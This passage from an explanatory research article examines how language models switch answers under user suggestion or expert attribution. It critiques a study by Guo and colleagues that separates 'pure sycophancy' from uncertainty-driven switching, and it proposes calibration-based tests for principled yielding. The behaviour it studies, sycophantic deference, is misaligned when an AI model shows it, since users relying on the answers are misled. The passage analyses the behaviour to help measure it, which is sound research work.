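| Average of all seven models | 10.1 | 37.6 | 29.0 | 39.6 |

The models switched more often when their answers had varied, though the difference was sometimes tiny. Llama's rate jumped to 77.2%, but that figure has a margin of error of roughly 14 points, because its three published rates for economics imply that its answers varied on only about 35 of the 844 questions.

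Guo and colleagues call switching answers at zero entropy (*H* = 0) "pure sycophancy" and attribute it to preference training. They attribute the additional switching at higher entropy to uncertainty, and conclude that earlier studies overestimated sycophancy by combining the two. The label "pure sycophancy" is doubtful because no user had endorsed the new answer; the message in the main test said only "Consider this alternative option". Wang and Koch found that a similar instruction swayed models more than a mention of supporters did. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that they didn't compare models before and after preference training.

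A model that gives the same answer 100 times also isn't necessarily certain or correct. If its consistent answers to diagnosis questions are right only 60% of the time, a well-calibrated model should be easy to persuade. The study's design may add to the problem, because Guo and colleagues describe the entropy as covering all ten original options, while the model later chose from four. If so, when a model always picked the same wrong answer, that answer would have been missing from the four options two-thirds of the time. The model would then have started from an answer it never favoured, and might have abandoned it for reasons other than sycophancy.

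Guo and colleagues also varied the suggested answer and its source. Models switched more readily to wrong answers that they had sometimes chosen on their own, which makes sense if they were weighing plausibility. They also generally switched more when the source was an attending physician or a panel of senior economists. For Mistral and Qwen, an expert source raised switching even when *H* was 0. For GPT-5.4, it mainly changed how switching rose with uncertainty, which is closer to what a reasonable listener would do.

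### What would calibrated yielding look like?

A model is *calibrated* if answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. To stay calibrated after taking a source into account, it has to multiply its odds by a likelihood ratio that matches the source's real reliability. The table applies the ethicist's ratio of 2.7 to a question with two possible answers on which the ethicist contradicts the model.

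| Confidence in its own answer before | After | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 31% | Switch |
| 70% | 47% | Switch |
| 75% | 53% | Keep the answer, with much less confidence |
| 95% | 88% | Keep the answer |
| 99% | 97% | Keep the answer |

A calibrated model would switch if its confidence was below about 73% and keep its answer otherwise. The threshold would be higher for a more reliable source. An overall flip rate can't show whether a model behaves like this, because a model that switched on 20% of questions could be switching on the right ones or at random.

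A model should also give a source's verdict the same weight whether it blames or excuses someone, provided the source is equally accurate in both cases. For example, an ethicist's disagreement should shift a model that is 70% sure the nurse did wrong as far as it shifts one that is 70% sure she did nothing wrong. A second message from the ethicist that gives no new reason should not shift the model further. Researchers can check whether models behave this way without knowing the right moral verdicts.

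Researchers can't check whether a model's confidence matches the moral truth in a disputed case, but they could test it on a related question that has a checkable answer. For example, they could have 100 people judge each of several hundred disputes after hearing both sides, and tell the model how often an ethicist's verdicts had matched the majority's on earlier cases. The model would then predict what most of the 100 people said about a new dispute, before and after learning the ethicist's verdict. Its predictions would show whether it gave the ethicist the right weight as a guide to other people's judgments, though not whether those people were right.
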